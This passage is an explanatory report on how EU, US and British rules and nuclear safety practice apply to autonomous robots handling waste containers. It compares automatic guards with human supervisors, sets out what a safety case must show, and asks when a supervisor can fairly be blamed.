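Besides the delay, the European Union has moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, in response to manufacturers' complaints about overlapping laws. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight. Until those apply, manufacturers of new robots work from the regulation's existing text.

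Even then, the added requirements will cover only high-risk AI. A robot's software counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives one example of a safety component, a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Software built for another purpose also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

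The Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special assessment includes systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". It does not include robot arms as such. In the container store, a slip detector that kept learning from each lift could be covered by this entry if a dropped vessel might harm someone. It is debatable whether a detector that stopped learning before delivery would be covered. An ordinary force limit would not be, because it contains no AI. A language model that planned the missions would be a borderline case, because a bad plan could be dangerous but conventional guards might perform all the safety functions.

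The AI Act could also cover robots at power stations because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, its listed uses include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. A robot maintaining a working reactor might qualify, but one in a waste store that generates no electricity is very unlikely to. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in service on the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

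### What nuclear regulators look for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide called NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how power plant designers have taken account of human abilities. One element of the guide is function allocation, for which reviewers check that the designer divided the work using a systematic method, such as those that Dickerson and colleagues describe, and can explain the result. People's functions include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

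Another element of NUREG-0711 covers *important human actions*, those that matter most to safety. The designer identifies them through risk analysis and must then address each one in the displays, procedures, training and final tests. NUREG-0711 is for power plants and their control rooms, so it does not directly govern a robot in a waste store, but the method would still work there. If dropping a vessel is the main danger and only the supervisor can confirm the grip, confirming the grip is an important human action, and the site should design the camera view to support it.

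In Britain, the operator of a licensed nuclear site has to produce a *safety case*, a documented argument with evidence that an activity is safe. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge it with the help of the office's *Safety Assessment Principles*, published in 2014. These give an order of preference for safety measures:

1. Passive features, which need no control system and no human action
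2. Automatic systems
3. Equipment that a person has to switch on when something goes wrong
4. Procedures that people have to follow
5. Measures that limit the consequences afterwards

In the container store, a padded bench is a passive feature, a force limit is automatic, and a supervisor watching for slips is near the bottom of the order. Under the principles, designers should also minimise reliance on human action to maintain or restore a safe state. The principles are guidance, so a site may depart from the order for good reasons. By law, the site must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

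### A workshop on robots the regulator might accept

The ONR sent six people to a workshop in Manchester in April 2019, where robotics researchers and nuclear companies discussed how a site could get permission to use autonomous robots. *Workshop Report* (Luckcuck, 2019) describes the four systems they examined: the manipulator used at JET, two laser cutters and a robot arm in a glovebox. The glovebox arm was entirely remote-controlled, but the other three had some automatic functions.

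Most of the proposed protection was physical. One laser could fire only when it pointed at a reinforced plate, so it could not cut through the wall of the room. The other worked inside a "fuse curtain" that cut the power if the beam left the safe area. Neither safeguard depended on an operator's attention or on the software that plans the cut.

According to Luckcuck, most nuclear operators habitually made no safety claims for software and assumed that it would fail. This approach simplifies the safety argument for a laser, because a steel plate stops the beam whatever the software does. It is harder to apply to a gripper, because a plate cannot detect whether a vessel is slipping. Luckcuck considered the habit a barrier to autonomy and wanted the industry to get better at specifying and verifying software, in addition to using physical guards.

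The participants disagreed less about autonomy than its reputation in the industry would suggest. They thought a fully autonomous robot could simplify a safety case because it does not tire or deviate from the task. But people might have to re-enter the hazardous area if the robot broke down, so participants wanted remote control as a backup and a way to remove a failed robot. They also suggested independent monitoring systems that would alert skilled staff to an approaching error, so that nobody had to supervise every action. Part of the delay in introducing autonomy came from the belief that operators did not want it and that the regulator would not readily permit it.

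Regulators have since addressed AI more directly. The US commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks machine decisions made without human intervention as more autonomous than those a person supervises. In 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which relates the risk of an AI system to both its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. Considering both is more useful for the container store than considering autonomy alone, because an unattended leak test and an unattended lift are equally autonomous but the consequences of failure are very different. The joint paper offers principles and creates no new legal requirements, so a site still has to make its argument under the existing rules.

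### Why a guard earns more credit than a watcher

A safety case would depend mainly on the automatic guard, which lowers the vessel when it measures a slip, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose the container robot makes 14,600 lifts a year and the vessel starts to slip in one lift out of 500, or about 29 times a year. Suppose also that the guard fails to lower the vessel once in 1,000 slips.

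| Protection | Expected drops |
|---|---|
| None | 29 a year |
| Supervisor who glances once a minute and saves one vessel in twelve | 27 a year |
| Supervisor who saves nine vessels in ten | 3 a year |
| Guard alone | One in 34 years |
| Guard, and a supervisor who saves one in twelve of the rest | One in 37 years |

The supervisor in the last row adds so little that a site would probably leave that contribution out of the safety case. The site could still keep the supervisor for other reasons and count any vessel they saved as an extra benefit.

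The site can also test the guard much more easily than the supervisor. As with harmful interventions, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The site can run these on the guard in 50 hours, using a dummy vessel and one deliberate slip a minute. Observing a supervisor's response to 3,000 real slips would take about a century. The site could stage slips more often, but the supervisor would then expect them.

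A guard does not automatically qualify for this credit. The 3,000 tests provide little evidence about a kind of slip that the engineers did not think of, perhaps with a wet vessel. The calculation also assumes that the slip and the guard's failure have separate causes. If a faulty force sensor makes the gripper hold the vessel too loosely and also gives the guard a normal reading, the guard may fail in the lifts where it is needed. A separate sensor for the guard would make the figure more believable. The supervisor also can't act as an independent check if their screen shows only readings from the gripper's sensor.

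### What a claim about a person needs

A safety case can depend on a person if the site describes a specific action and shows that people can do it. "The supervisor will monitor the lift" is too vague to test. "The supervisor will order the robot to lower a slipping vessel before it falls" can be tested, and needs evidence on several points:

- The supervisor gets a clear signal that something is wrong.
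- The time available is longer than the time required, with a margin.
- Ordinary staff succeed in realistic trials, with their usual other duties and without knowing when the fault will come.
- The controls still work in the conditions that caused the fault.
- Training and repeated checks keep the result valid in later years.

The US commission's reviewers compare the time available with the time required for some manual actions that back up a plant's digital protection systems. They expect the applicant to estimate both times and then confirm the estimates with trained operators in a simulator. For the slipping vessel, the time required can exceed the time available. The slip is visible for 10 seconds, but a supervisor who glances at the screen once a minute may need up to 65 seconds to notice it and respond.

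The site can make a much better safety claim for the supervisor's consent to open a dented container, because the robot has not touched the lid and can wait while the supervisor studies the pictures for as long as necessary or asks a colleague. To test this, the site could show supervisors a set of pictures in which dangerous dents are about as rare as they are at work, and count how many of the dangerously dented containers they approve for opening.

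### Two safety cases for the container store

The automatic guards would be almost the same under both arrangements. The main difference is in what the site has to claim about people.

| What the site must show | Supervised autonomy | Mission-based automation |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper can't crush a vessel | Automatic force limit | Automatic force limit |
| A slipping vessel doesn't fall | Guard; no credit for the supervisor | Guard |
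| The grip is secure before a full lift | The supervisor checks during a pause, or sensors confirm it | Sensors confirm it |
| The robot doesn't open a badly dented container | The supervisor looks at each container | Software detects the dent, and the robot leaves the container in the rack |
| The instructions are right | The supervisor checks each command | The supervisor and a colleague check the whole mission |
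| Someone can recover a stuck vessel | The supervisor, at once | A trained person on call; the vessel must be safe until then |

With mission-based automation, the site no longer has to make several claims about a person's attention during the night, but it relies more on the approval given the evening before. A wrong weight limit in a mission can affect all 40 containers, rather than the one it would affect if a supervisor typed it for a single container. The site would therefore need evidence that reviewers find errors in missions, which it could get by planting a few errors and counting how many they catch.

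The site also has to show more about its software when a mission runs unattended. Under supervised autonomy, a robot that can't recognise dents is acceptable because the supervisor looks at each container. For an unattended mission, the site has to show how often the software misses a dent, and the operators at the Manchester workshop preferred not to make that kind of claim. The site could reduce what it has to show by having a person pick out the dented containers beforehand.

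### Can the supervisor fairly be blamed?

If a vessel falls, investigators will ask what the supervisor was doing, but blaming the supervisor is fair only if they could have noticed the fault, had time to prevent the damage and had a command that would have worked. If a fault appears in the last two seconds of an approach, even a supervisor who is watching carefully won't have time to prevent the damage.

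A supervisor can also break a duty without causing the accident that follows. Suppose a supervisor is watching a film when a vessel slips. The site can discipline them for watching it. But if the site's own instructions called for one glance a minute, a supervisor who followed them would have saved only one such vessel in twelve, so the film probably made no difference. By contrast, a supervisor who had a clear picture of a crack and unlimited time, but approved the container without looking, had real control over the outcome.

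The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the first position a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little control can absorb the blame for the whole system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The operator could have seen the pedestrian in time, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided there was no basis for charging Uber, although the company had removed the second operator and rarely reviewed its recordings.

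It is still reasonable to argue for naming one responsible person, because doing so discourages carelessness and keeps people from shifting blame to one another. A ship's captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep, but also has the authority to refuse to sail, slow down or call for more crew. A supervisor who can't reject an unsafe mission or stop the robot without being reprimanded lacks that authority but is still held responsible.

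British law places much of the responsibility on the organisation. The holder of a nuclear site licence is liable for injury and damage from its nuclear material whether or not anyone was at fault, while employees must take reasonable care. The EU's machinery rules mainly bind manufacturers. The Commission must carry some requirements over from the AI Act into these rules, but not the duty on a system's user to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. For a robot covered only by the machinery rules, that duty would have to come from workplace safety law or from the site itself.

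Judging a supervisor fairly also requires records. For some machines that learn and work at varying levels of autonomy, the European Union requires the control system to allow data on the software's safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year. This data serves only to show the authorities that the machine complies with the rules, so supervisors can't count on it for their defence. It also doesn't have to include what was on the supervisor's screen. A site should therefore save the pictures and alerts as they appeared at the desk, with the time of each, because the robot's log may show a slip several seconds before the supervisor could have seen it.
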